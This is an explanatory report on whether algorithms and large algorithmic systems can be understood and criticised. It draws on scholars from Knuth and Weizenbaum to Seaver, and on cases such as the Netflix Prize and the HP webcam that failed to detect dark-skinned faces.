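# Can complicated algorithmic systems be understood? What published algorithms reveal and what they leave hidden

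## Algorithm, program, system: what the dispute is about

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for computing something, such as how to put a list of names in alphabetical order. Companies and public bodies use software built from algorithms to rank posts on social media, match children to schools, work out welfare payments and find faces in camera images. The people affected often want to know how the software produced its result, and so do the journalists, regulators and courts who take up their complaints. Scholars have disagreed since at least 2013 about whether anyone can find out.

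In *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*, an article on the ethics of computer vision, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) grant that some complicated algorithmic systems "may be unknowable in practical terms", citing the anthropologist Nick Seaver. But they say other algorithms are "published, legible, and comprehensible", and call it "silly" to assume that nobody can scrutinise any of them. Seaver was concerned with more than trade secrets. According to Helmond (2013), in *Notes from #MIT8*, he argued in a 2013 talk at MIT that nobody can know an algorithm without understanding the context in which engineers make it.

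The concession in that passage is about "systems" and the objection is about "algorithms", so both could be true, depending on what those words mean.

### Three things that go by one name

In April 1966 the *Communications of the ACM*, a leading periodical in the young field of computer science, printed a letter in which T. Wangsness and J. Franklin asked readers to define "algorithm" and "formula" and to state the difference.

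Two answers came, and Sandvig and colleagues quote both. Huber (1966), in *Algorithm and Formula*, defined an algorithm as a finite sequence of rules that turns some input into some output after a finite number of steps. He also applied the word to any program written in an algorithmic language. Knuth (1966), in *Algorithm and program; information and data*, distinguished algorithms from programs. He defined an algorithm as "an abstract method for computing some function", and a program as such a method written out in a particular language.

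Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, imagines a professor who explains one algorithm to a class and asks the students to program it. If the students don't copy from each other, they will write many different programs. Each program is an algorithm in Huber's wider usage, but in Knuth's they all implement the same algorithm. Yanofsky thinks current usage matches Knuth's.

Knuth's version also has a difficulty, which he admitted. Yanofsky quotes him as saying that he knows no way to define any particular algorithm "except in a programming language". Readers only ever see the abstract method in some written form, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) points out that people can reasonably disagree about whether two written forms express the same method.

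Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates this with two versions of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. The first version subtracts repeatedly. Starting from 48 and 18, it takes 18 from 48 twice to get 12, takes 12 from 18 to get 6, then takes 6 from 12 twice to get 0, so the answer is 6. The second version replaces each run of subtractions with a single instruction, "take the remainder", and gets 12, 6 and 0 in three steps. Any program that follows the first version also follows the second, because repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. But a program that follows the second need not follow the first, because it can find remainders another way. Seiller concludes that the two versions are neither the same algorithm nor wholly separate ones.

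A published algorithm leaves some choices to the programmer, so a reader who knows only the remainder version from a textbook cannot tell how a given program finds its remainders.

In common use, Sandvig and colleagues write, the word "algorithm" can "sloppily" include people, institutions, computers, data centres and even electricity, and "Google's algorithm" can mean all the software of a large platform. They accept these uses as valid but set them aside. Gillespie, in *Algorithm*, observes that critics who complain about Facebook's algorithm are often complaining about the company and its staff's choices. In the published version of the essay, *Keyword* (2016), he writes that algorithms are "often quite simple things" to software engineers, while for the public the word names something "unattainably complex".

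Experts also use "algorithm" loosely. Quartz's *The biggest buzzword in Silicon Valley doesn't make any sense* reports that when Seaver sat in on engineers' meetings, he heard them sometimes stretch the word to include "teams of people and their decisions". In *Algorithms as culture*, Seaver therefore resists the advice that scholars should adopt the computer scientists' definition. At the 2013 panel, by Helmond's account, Nancy Baym remarked that "the" algorithm might be 500 algorithms made by 1,000 engineers, and the discussion turned to whether "algorithmic systems" would be the better term.

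In this report, an *algorithm* is an abstract method in Knuth's sense. A *program* is one or, usually, many such methods written in a programming language. An *algorithmic system* consists of the deployed programs together with their data, settings, operators and users.

### One sort, two programs and a feed

Suppose four posts are dated 3 May, 1 May, 4 May and 2 May, and a reader wants the newest first. An algorithm called insertion sort takes the posts one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. It starts with the 3 May post, then puts 1 May after it, 4 May at the front, and 2 May between 3 May and 1 May.

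One programmer might write this in Python and rearrange the posts within a single list, while another writes it in Java and copies each post into a second list. Their source code (the text that programmers write and read, which other software turns into instructions for the machine) might not have a single line in common. Most programmers would still call them the same algorithm, and could check either one in a few minutes.

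One of those programs might sort the posts in a social media feed, under a tab marked "Latest". Before it runs, other code collects the candidate posts and removes any that come from accounts the user has blocked or that a spam filter has flagged. Someone at the company has decided whether "date" means the day of posting or the day of the last edit. A setting limits the list to 200 posts. A user can understand insertion sort perfectly and still not know why her friend's post is missing.

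Dourish notes in *Algorithms and their others* that real programs also read files, connect to servers, check for errors and keep logs, and that much of this belongs to no algorithm in the textbook sense. Dourish adds that in a large program, an algorithm that a textbook shows in one piece can be scattered in snippets across many modules and mixed with pieces of other algorithms.

Dourish also notes that a procedure for sorting numbers should work equally well on names, files or dates. The company can therefore replace the date with a score without changing the sort. Suppose the score is the chance that the user will like a post plus 10 times the chance that she will reply to it. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.40 and ranks first. If the company lowers the multiplier for replies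 from 10 to 1, the scores become 0.21 and 0.13 and the order flips, although the sort hasn't changed.

The 1 and the 10 are parameters, numbers that a program uses and that somebody can change without redesigning its steps. These parameters are *ranking weights*, which a platform's staff choose. Gillespie thinks designers improve their systems mostly by tuning such numbers and seldom by redesigning the algorithm.

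The chances of a like or a reply come from a *learned model*, a large set of numbers called *model weights* that nobody picks by hand. A training procedure sets these numbers using the company's records of what users did in the past. It makes predictions, compares them with what the users actually did, adjusts the numbers to shrink the error, and repeats this a great many times. "Algorithm" has yet another meaning here. The statistician Kristian Lum, quoted in FlowingData's *Definition of an algorithm*, says that people in machine learning usually use the word for the instructions a computer follows to learn from data, and call the result a model. A company could publish the algorithm in that sense, the training procedure, and still keep back the model that produces the predictions.

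### Unknowable to whom?

"Unknowable", like "algorithm", is ambiguous. Something is unknowable in principle if no amount of time, access or skill would help, and unknowable only in practice if the people who want to know it lack enough time, access or skill.

Computer science does have limits that hold in principle. For example, Yanofsky mentions that no general procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two compute the same function. But one can still prove that some particular pairs agree, as with the two date sorts above.

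Size alone can make a program hard to understand in practice. Dourish says that many contemporary programs have hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. Reading a million-line program at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 174 working days, and five seconds is not long enough to understand much. Learned models present the same problem. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has so many connections and weights. It adds that machine learning will often make systems opaque in principle too, but others dispute this.

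A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or cannot follow its workings, so it may be opaque to one person and not to another. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases the philosopher Paul Humphreys as saying that a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time to use what she finds. By this definition, opacity depends partly on cost. A hospital might pay for a six-month examination of a system that sets drug doses, but nobody would pay for the same examination of a music playlist.

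Whether a system can be understood depends on the purpose as much as on the person, so one person can learn all they need about a system that another has no hope of understanding. An engineer hunting a bug in the feed needs the exact lines that failed. A user whose posts have stopped reaching her friends needs the one reason that applied to her. A regulator who suspects that the feed buries posts in a minority language may need no code, only a large enough record of what the feed showed to whom. Dourish discusses patent disputes, in which the parties argue over whether a piece of code implements a protected algorithm. They have to work backwards from the code to the method, which he considers much harder than going from method to code.

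In the best-known account of the obstacles, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the workings to itself. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people are not trained to read code. The third is scale and learning, where a model trained on masses of data relies on statistical patterns that do not match the way people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "cognitive mismatch".

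*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that she separated them because each needs a different remedy. For example, publishing the feed's source code would end one kind of secrecy but would not help a user who cannot program.

An audit examines a system to check how it behaves or whether it meets some standard. In a *code audit*, the examiner reads the source code. In an *output audit*, she feeds the system inputs or watches its results without reading the code, for instance by opening test accounts and recording which posts each one receives. Dourish, discussing Burrell's list, thinks audits are most effective against secrecy and least effective against learned patterns. He seems to mean inspecting the algorithm itself, which is a different question from the one the regulator asks when she records who saw what.

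### Where the positions part

Some of the dispute disappears once the terms are defined. Nobody in this literature claims that insertion sort is beyond human understanding, and Sandvig and colleagues concede that some large systems are. Much disagreement remains, and the feed is a convenient example of it.

If the company released the feed's source code, it is unclear how much the code would reveal about what users see, since the release might leave out the learned model, the spam filter's list and the current ranking weights. It is also unclear whether anyone would read it. People who argue for publication tend to rely on the claim that a programmer could follow the code, but the benefits they promise depend on some programmer actually doing so.

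People disagree about whether learned models differ from ordinary programs in kind or only in degree. Some see a model with a billion weights as a very long program, hard to understand for the same reasons as any other long program. Others hold that its weights contain nothing a person could read, even with unlimited patience.

The parties also disagree about what to judge. Sandvig and colleagues want to criticize a particular published method on ethical grounds. Gillespie doubts that this would reveal much of interest, because if "algorithm" means what engineers mean by it, the inquiry covers only the politics of choosing one sorting method over another, and bigger questions, such as why the list is alphabetical at all, concern other parts of the system.

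Some would also question whether following the steps is necessary. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) accepts that machine learning can produce unintuitive relationships between inputs and outputs, but argues that this obstacle is exaggerated, since disclosing a system's objectives or its training data already permits meaningful scrutiny. It also warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because opacity can help the people who run a system escape accountability for it.

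## The case that large systems cannot be understood in practice

In July 2016 the technology magazine *The Verge* ran the headline "Deep learning is creating computer systems we don't fully understand". The writer Kathrin Passig, in an essay for Eurozine, found this odd because it implies that people had fully understood the systems they used until then. In 1987 an editor at *Der Spiegel* had already told two computer scientists that complex operations often baffle even the programmers who wrote them. Passig traced the complaint to the 1960s, and found nearly all the current criticism of machine learning in a single chapter from 1976. So most of the case for unknowable systems predates modern machine learning, and whether machine learning makes systems harder to understand is a separate question. The arguments rest on different obstacles, which don't all apply to the same systems.

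### Size and lost history

The 1976 chapter on "incomprehensible programs" is in *Computer Power and Human Reason* by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. He had already made the argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science* in 1972. There he began with two programs that he thought people could understand. Dendral contained more knowledge of chemistry than many chemists with doctorates had, and Mathlab contained similarly advanced knowledge of applied mathematics. Both were based on explicit theories. If a user disagreed with an answer from Mathlab, and the program had no bug, she was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics that she could look up.

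Weizenbaum contrasted these with the programs that governments and armies relied on, such as the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. He called them "enormous patchworks of programming techniques". A team works on such a system for years and adds whatever makes it work better, without any theory of why the whole system produces the answers it does. By the time it is used, most of the original programmers have left or turned to other work. From then on, Weizenbaum argued, no single person or small team can understand its inner workings.

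He concluded that people end up making decisions by rules that nobody explicitly knows, and that they cannot change the rules because any substantial change is likely to break the whole system. His example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but too many people depended on. In the 1976 version, which Passig quotes, he added that such systems "can therefore only grow".

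Weizenbaum also thought that this put the systems beyond criticism. His father used to invoke authority by saying "it is written", and Weizenbaum could then read the text, imagine its author, infer the author's values and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no authors in that sense, he wrote, so they gave a critic nothing to disagree with. Anyone who wants to criticise an algorithm as they would a book has to answer this objection, because the text of a patchwork system may not express any author's reasons.

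The argument is stronger when it rests on a system's lost history than on its length. In a 1987 interview that Passig quotes, Weizenbaum doubted that anyone could ever properly comprehend something as vast as Globus, a program that simulated the world economy. But Globus had only about 10,000 lines, which a person could read in 14 hours at five seconds a line, and by 2013 the average iPhone app was about five times as long. His better reason was that large systems are "a consequence of their history and that history is no longer available". A reader might find that a program multiplies one country's exports by 0.93 and have no idea whether the number came from trade data, a guess, or an attempt to stop the simulation from crashing.

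Passig found the same kind of loss at Scotland's largest telescope, in St Andrews. It is more than fifty years old, and records of its many modifications exist only in scattered fragments. It still works largely because one retired computer scientist has studied those modifications in his spare time, so a patient person can sometimes recover a lost history. Weizenbaum's argument is strongest for a system like a benefits program that a series of contractors has amended for thirty years without writing down why. It is weak where the staff recorded the reason for each change, and he exempted programs that rest on a theory.

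One of his students added a qualification. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, pointed out that the same airline reservation system might be crystal clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who try to modify it. Obscure code worried Rosenberg less than systems that nobody could relate to the problem they supposedly solved, because the designers had trimmed the problem to suit the computer. Tidier code would not help with that. (The computer scientist Joshua Kroll has since argued that people can understand any system through its purpose and its results, which would answer much of Weizenbaum's complaint.)

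Engineers now routinely change systems they don't fully understand, contrary to the claim that nobody can. A software engineer who blogs as nelhage explains how. Suppose a comment in the code says that something "can never happen". An engineer could try to reason through the whole system to check whether that is true, or she could add a line that records when it does happen, release the new version and wait.

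### Parts that call on each other

Weizenbaum's 1976 chapter drew on an essay by Marvin Minsky, his MIT colleague and a founder of artificial intelligence research. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood ... Ideas* (1967), Minsky argued against the belief that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do.

He began with an eight-line program for square roots, for which the belief is harmless. To find the square root of 2, the program starts with a guess of 1 and averages it with 2 divided by 1, which gives 1.5. It averages 1.5 with 2 divided by 1.5 to get about 1.417, and repeats this once more to get about 1.4142. The square of that is within 0.001 of 2, so the program stops. (In the copy of the essay now online, the last line prints the leftover error instead of the root. A reader can spot the slip in a minute, because there are only eight lines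 to check.)

A program from Bertram Raphael's 1964 dissertation was harder to follow. It accepted facts in English and answered questions about them. The word "has" can mean "owns" or "has as a part", so Raphael wrote a separate procedure to choose between the two meanings, which Minsky compared to a little trial court. The procedure checked whether the program's stored facts included something that had the object as a part, and whether they included someone who owned one. If only one of these was true, it chose that meaning.

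Suppose a user tells the program that a chain is part of a bicycle, then types that Dick has a chain. The program concludes that the chain is part of Dick. If the user had first said that John owns a chain, the program would have found evidence for both meanings of "has". It would then have applied a finer test, found that Dick is a person like John, and correctly concluded that Dick owns the chain.

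The same sentence therefore has different effects depending on what came before it. A large program may contain many such procedures, and each can call others. Ten procedures make 45 pairs that might interact, and 1,000 make 499,500. Minsky said that a programmer who wrote every rule may still have only a sketchy idea of when a given procedure will run.

Patches make large programs even harder to understand. Minsky described how Warren Teitelman developed a program for a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals cross a river in a boat that holds two, and missionaries get eaten wherever cannibals outnumber them. When the program let missionaries get eaten, Teitelman typed in an instruction to reject the moves that caused it. He could do this without knowing much about how the program measured its progress or where in the code it did so. But another patch might make the program skip that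 measurement in certain positions, and then a missionary would get eaten anyway. The programmer could then study the whole program and repair it properly, or add one more patch. Programmers who keep patching, Minsky wrote, begin "to hope instead of know". He added that once several people patch the same program from different terminals, "there isn't any one programmer", and none of them understands all of it.

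The blogger nelhage, who worked on infrastructure at the payments company Stripe, says that when a system grows fast under competing pressures, its features may work almost "by chance", because distant pieces of code happen to interact in particular ways. When a database crashed, he would search unfamiliar code and logs for the cause. He found a fair number of bugs this way, but he and his colleagues eventually gave up on explaining many other failures. Thousands of processes may be sending messages to one server, and an engineer may need to know the exact order in which the messages arrived to reconstruct a failure.

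Minsky was mostly writing about prediction, but people who complain about a system usually want an explanation of something that has already happened. Once Raphael's program has concluded that Dick is partly made of chain, a programmer can trace the mistake quite quickly, even if nobody can foresee everything the program will conclude. Tracing a mistake is much harder in a program spread over thousands of machines, and impossible if nobody kept the logs. Minsky's argument hardly applies to programs whose parts run in a fixed order and never call each other back, such as a calculation that adds up a household's income, subtracts an allowance and multiplies the rest by a rate.

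Engineers could also understand some problems that they don't bother to investigate. Websites receive many strange error reports from visitors with old browsers or faulty extensions. The same blogger thinks engineers could explain most of these one by one, but calls the work "a colossal waste of effort" because each error turns up only once or twice. He still considers computers mostly comprehensible. I suspect engineers could explain much of what people call unknowable, but don't bother to.

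Passig adds two reasons, bugs and borrowed code. Even a simple program relies on longer libraries that strangers wrote, and it runs on chips that engineers have designed with other software since the 1970s. This is true of everything that runs on a computer, including insertion sort. People understand insertion sort without studying the chip, though the hidden layers matter when something in them fails.

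### Eight hundred models

In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. Two years later *The New York Times* reported that Chris Volinsky, a member of one of the leading teams, admitted that the team's program had become a black box, "its internal logic unknowable". Passig recounts in Eurozine that she asked Volinsky on Twitter whether the newspaper had got it right. "It's a fair quote," he replied, explaining that the final solution combined more than 800 models and that there was "no way to comprehend that fully".

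The simplest way to combine models is a weighted average. Suppose three models predict that a customer will give a film 3.2, 4.1 and 3.6 stars, and the team gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined prediction is 3.55 stars. With three models, somebody can look into why one of them predicted 4.1 for this customer. With 800 models of equal weight, each would count for an eighth of one per cent. The team could print a complete and correct list of all 800 contributions to the prediction, but nobody would learn from it why the customer should like the film.

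The people who built this program could not fully comprehend it even while they were working on it. Their difficulty did not come from lost history or from the program being the work of many people who didn't know each other. They knew how they had made and combined the models, and they could measure how accurate the result was, but they could not explain a particular prediction in terms of people and films.

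Systems that blend a great many predictions are hard to understand, but this difficulty disappears when a short formula or a few models are enough. Operators can often choose the simpler system. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, two Netflix engineers, wrote on the company's blog in 2012 that Netflix had adopted two models from an earlier stage of the Netflix Prize contest. They wrote that the company had tested some of the later methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

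### Understanding that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), conceded more than the others. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people may be able to comprehend any machine they make "sooner or later". But he worried that this understanding would often come too late to be useful, and that criticism of a machine may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

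One of Wiener's examples is a driver who hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. Another is the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, who is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch would not have helped him, because he did not know when to press it. A bottle factory is not especially fast, so its speed matters here only relative to how soon the owner finds out what is happening. Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs.

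Wiener also had learning machines in mind. The checkers programs of the day scored each possible move by factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The learning versions also periodically reviewed past games to work out which weighting of the factors was most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. But the point about time doesn't depend on learning, since the bottle factory example involves none.

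How much the point matters depends on what a system does. An automatic weapon, or a program that trades shares, can do irreversible harm before anyone begins to investigate, and Wiener was thinking of "push-button war". An algorithm that matches pupils to schools runs once a year, and officials can examine the result before term starts. A welfare office can suspend a decision and pay back the money. In cases like these, whether understanding comes in time depends largely on the operator, who can slow the system down or delay its effects. Late understanding can also be useful to a court that awards damages or to a historian, since both can wait for years.

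If an investigator spends six months studying a social media feed, the feed may have changed by the time she finishes.

### Nothing fixed to understand

Nick Seaver made a similar argument in a 2013 talk. According to Helmond, he called it problematic to work out Google's or Facebook's ranking by experiment, as researchers who could not see inside it had tried to do. The systems change over time, and they behave differently at first than they do once they have adjusted to a user. A researcher who opens ten new accounts learns how the feed treats new accounts, but she can't assume it treats someone who has used it for ten years the same way.

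In Social Science Space's interview *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), Seaver said that Facebook's feed results from "a great pile of human decisions", and that if it works differently next week, it will be because people chose to change it. He said that getting a job at the company would not solve the problem of understanding the feed, since the programmers he talked to often worked on small pieces and felt little closeness to the whole system.

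Users are part of the system too. Someone on a dating site might guess how the matching works and change her behaviour to suit. Even if her guess is wrong, the engineers then have to account for her odd behaviour, so the guess affects the system. Seaver concludes that no one part of the system can be identified as the real algorithm. He therefore calls algorithms "multiples" and recommends research methods that don't depend on access to a single hidden object.

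Experiments multiply the versions further. If a platform runs ten tests at once and each divides users into two groups, up to 1,024 versions of the feed are running.

This is a problem for the demand that companies disclose how their systems work. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object that advocates of transparency sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They ask whether anyone can ever open a "black box" and whether that would be enough, and they list ten limits of transparency. One is that a disclosure can be so large that it hides what matters. Another is that systems change, so what an outsider sees may soon be out of date. For example, the ranking code that X has released since 2023 can at best show the system as it stood at each release.

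*Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* (2016), by the sociologist Daniel Neyland, follows people inside a project trying to develop accountable, "ethical" video surveillance that would alert staff to events such as abandoned luggage. It is easy to write a rule that flags any bag-shaped object that has been away from a person for longer than a set time. But whether a traveller who has gone to buy coffee gets into trouble depends on the camera angle, the crowd, the set time and what the guard does with the alert. Neyland doubts that algorithms have a fixed character and predictable power of their own, and he studies how the people around a system make sense of it and account for it to each other.

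Bucher (2018), in *Neither Black nor Box*, asks how anyone can know algorithms if they are multiple and variable. She suggests asking when an algorithm matters and on whose behalf, and treating the claim that algorithms are black boxes as partly political. A company that says its feed changes too much to explain may be right, but it may also benefit from saying so.

Seaver's description fits social media feeds and search engines well. It fits a benefit formula badly if the formula is set in a regulation, changes only when someone amends it and treats all claimants alike. Even for feeds, it shows less than it may seem to, because software teams normally keep a dated record of every code change, and a company that runs experiments has to know which users are in which group. An engineer with those records can often establish which version a given user had on a given day. Outsiders usually can't,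 because the records are secret. Even when the details keep changing, nelhage finds, knowledge of a system's overall design may stay valid.

Seaver also defines the system broadly. If it includes the engineers' habits and the users' theories about it, then certainly nobody knows all of it, though hardly anyone needs to.

### Limits in principle

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem went further than any of these writers. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which Passig discusses in Eurozine, he foresaw "very large black boxes" that nobody could understand because they would have no algorithm. He used "algorithm" to mean something that people can repeat and use to predict what comes next, and he observed that a society need not behave the same way when a situation recurs. Ordinary software, by contrast, produces the same output if the code, inputs, stored data, timing and any random numbers are all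 the same. Lem's remark suits a feed together with its users, who may read an article about the ranking and start to post differently.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof, now called Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can take any program and always answer correctly whether it has a given behavioral property. The theorem covers every behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. A property is behavioral if any two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. "Never shows a post from a blocked account" is a behavioral property, while "has fewer than 1,000 lines" describes only the program's text.

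The proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop. Then a programmer could write a program, called Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the checker outputs yes and stops if it outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong and no such checker can exist.

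Now suppose somebody had a perfect tester for the property of never showing a post from a blocked account. For any program M and any input, one could write a new program that runs M on that input, ignores the result, and then shows a post from a blocked account. The new program shows the forbidden post if M stops, and shows nothing if M runs forever. Running the tester on the new program would therefore reveal whether M stops, which would solve the halting problem, so the tester can't exist either. The same argument works for any other property that the theorem covers, with a different last step. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the last step is a program that lacks it. Otherwise, the last step is a program that has it.

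Rice's theorem rules out one method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Suppose the last step of a feed deletes every post whose author the user has blocked and shows the rest. Anyone who can read those few lines of code can prove that no blocked author's post is shown, however complicated the ranking before them is. The theorem also does not rule out a tester that sometimes replies "don't know" but is right whenever it gives an answer. People sometimes take results like this to mean more than they do. Minsky complained in 1967 about a similar use of Gödel's theorem, from which some writers inferred that machines could never fully take over the work of discovery.

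The theorem also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could run it until it stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat forever. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so for real machines the obstacle is again practical.

Proofs about particular programs can take enormous effort. Passig quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote that large teams working for years cannot prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. But in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification says. That proof required an exact specification. A rule such as "never shows a post from a blocked account" is easy to make exact, but a regulator who suspects that a feed buries posts in a minority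 language would first have to define how far down the list counts as buried.

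## The case that published algorithms can be read and criticised

Some algorithms have an author whose values a critic can infer and dispute, which Weizenbaum complained the Pentagon's patched-together programs lacked. The standard method for finding faces in photographs in the 2000s came from a paper by two computer scientists, and Boston's public schools posted the rule that assigned children to schools on their website. Sandvig and colleagues argue that critics should read algorithms like these closely, because the technical details can contain ethical problems that people miss when they discuss only the whole system.

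They were answering scholars who had warned that basic algorithms are a poor subject for ethical criticism. These scholars argued that an algorithm may be too complex to follow, kept secret by a company, readable only by specialists, or so general that any harm comes from how people use it.

### Four reasons to leave algorithms alone

Sandvig and colleagues point out that many algorithms are in computer science textbooks. A company can keep its program secret, but programmers seldom invent a new way to sort a list or find a face in an image when a good one is already published. An outsider can therefore often read the likely candidates, even without knowing which one the company picked.

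Sandvig and colleagues answer the objection that algorithms are too technical by saying that critics can learn. Their model is the film historian Richard Dyer, who studied film chemistry, lens apertures, developing times and lighting, and found that from the 1840s photographers had adjusted all of these to get white faces right. As late as the 1970s, 3M graded videotape with a pale orange test signal called "skin". Sandvig and colleagues think critics now need a similar grasp of mathematics and code, and they wrote their article as a team of a computer scientist, an applied mathematician, an artist and a social scientist. Most people affected by an algorithm don't have such a team, so in practice they will depend on someone else's reading.

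They deal with complexity mostly by choosing something smaller to study. An airport's surveillance system may be too big to understand, but the step that locates faces in the picture is an algorithm in Knuth's narrow sense, and a reader can study it separately. This is a good reply to the claim that all algorithms are too complex. It doesn't solve Minsky's problem, because a reader who can follow each of a thousand parts may still be unable to predict what they will do together.

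The objection from generality is that the same algorithm can do good in one place and harm in another, so critics should judge the place. Sandvig and colleagues answer that an algorithm may also have the same consequences wherever people use it. Their example comes from Matthew Crain's research on online advertising. The company DoubleClick chose advertisements by linking a user's online activity to a real person's demographic details and past purchases, while Google chose them from the search terms typed into a particular browser. Any company that adopts DoubleClick's method needs a huge database about identifiable people, and somebody might steal or misuse it. A critic can see this from the method's inputs, without knowing anything else about the company. (Of the three kinds of ethical reasoning that Sandvig and colleagues consider, they find that judging by consequences suits algorithms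 best.)

Regulators have sometimes reasoned this way too. Sandvig and colleagues mention rules that barred travel-booking systems from ranking an airline's more profitable itineraries above shorter and cheaper ones.

### The webcam that lost a face

Their opening case is a video from December 2009. Wanda Zamen, who is white, and her co-worker Desi Cryer, who is Black, were trying out a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer with a camera meant to follow the user's face. It followed Zamen but not Cryer. "Hewlett-Packard computers are racist," Cryer joked in the video, which millions of people watched.

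HP replied in a blog post, which The Register (2009) quotes, that the camera used "standard algorithms" that measure the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose. It added that the camera might have difficulty "seeing" this contrast without enough light on the face. Consumer Reports then tested the webcam and found that it needed light from the front, and that people with darker skin seemed to have to sit closer, according to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009).

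For example, suppose a program measures brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and reports a face where a band across the eyes is at least 40 points darker than the band just below it. In a dim room, a light-skinned face might measure 90 across the eyes and 180 across the cheeks, a difference of 90, so the program finds it. A dark-skinned face in the same room might measure 30 and 60, and the program misses it because the difference is only 30. With twice as much light on that face, the measurements become 60 and 120, and the program finds it because the difference is now 60.

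This supports HP's explanation that the light was to blame, but the programmer also chose to compare differences in brightness. If she had compared ratios, the program would have treated the two faces alike even in the dim room, because in both the eyes are half as bright as the cheeks. Ratios wouldn't fix everything, since dim pictures also contain more random noise. Still, anyone who can read the method can see that the dim light did harm partly because of a line the programmer could have written differently.

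Sandvig and colleagues think HP probably used a method descended from one that Chetverikov and Lerch published in 1992, which looks for a pattern of dark and light blobs. They say dark skin is a challenge for this method because it depends on the contrast between the skin and the whites of the eyes. That looks like a mistake, since the whites of the eyes stand out more against dark skin. Time's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* gives an explanation that makes more sense. It says detectors look for shadows, such as the eye sockets, which can look like two dark circles when the contrast is high. These shadows are faint on a dark face in a dim room.

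HP had other published methods to choose from. One compares the colours in the picture with a fixed palette of skin colours, so somebody has to decide in advance what counts as skin, and the program will miss people whose skin colour the palette leaves out. Another looks for the edge where a person's outline meets the background. Skin colour then matters much less, but the program might miss a man with black hair in front of a black curtain. A third learns from example photographs, and its results depend on who is in them. Each method is likely to fail with different people. Sandvig and colleagues conclude that a company that picks a method is also choosing a definition of a face.

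Some evidence suggests that a different choice would have helped. Sensible Vision, which made face-recognition software for some Dell computers, told Time that its software had no trouble detecting Cryer's face in the YouTube video. The company was praising its own product, but anyone with the software could easily have checked the claim.

Nobody seems to have intended this. HP's developers treated the behaviour as an error. Sandvig and colleagues report that HP corrected it with a software update within a few weeks. They think the failure to test on Black skin was a notable mistake, and that it would be fruitless to look for someone with racist intentions.

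### Standard methods that engineers forget

HP's description of its camera also fits a more famous method, which Viola and Jones described in *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (2001). Zhang (2010) credits their work with making face detection practical in digital cameras.

Their program slides a small window over the picture and compares the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. Adding up every pixel in every rectangle would be too slow, so the program first makes a table that gives, for each point in the picture, the total brightness of everything above it and to its left. To get the total for a rectangle, it takes the entry at the bottom right corner, subtracts the entries at the top right and bottom left, and adds back the entry at the top left, because the two subtractions removed that area twice. A rectangle of 200 pixels then takes four look-ups instead of 200.

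A training procedure selects which rectangles to compare by finding the comparisons that best separate pictures of faces from other pictures. The first comparison it selected tests whether the eye region is darker than the nose and cheeks. Readers can check this themselves because *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm* (Wang, 2014) explains the method and supplies software, datasets and an online demo.

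That first comparison is almost exactly what HP said its camera measured. Viola and Jones wrote their 2001 report at a research laboratory of Compaq, which HP bought the next year. This doesn't prove that the webcam used their method, because other detectors rely on the same shadows. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) also describes a step that evens out the contrast within each window, which should have made Cryer's face easier to find. If HP used their method, either its program left out that step or something else went wrong, such as too few dark faces among the training photographs. An outsider can work this out from the papers, but would need HP's program to find out whether it used the method and why it failed.

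HP itself may not have been able to settle the question quickly. It declined to tell Time how involved it had been in designing the software. Makers of camera parts often supply the software too, so many brands could have been using the same flawed code. Time tested two Sony cameras and found that they also tended not to detect people with dark complexions. HP wrote on its blog that it was "working with our partners to learn more", which suggests that its staff couldn't just look up the answer.

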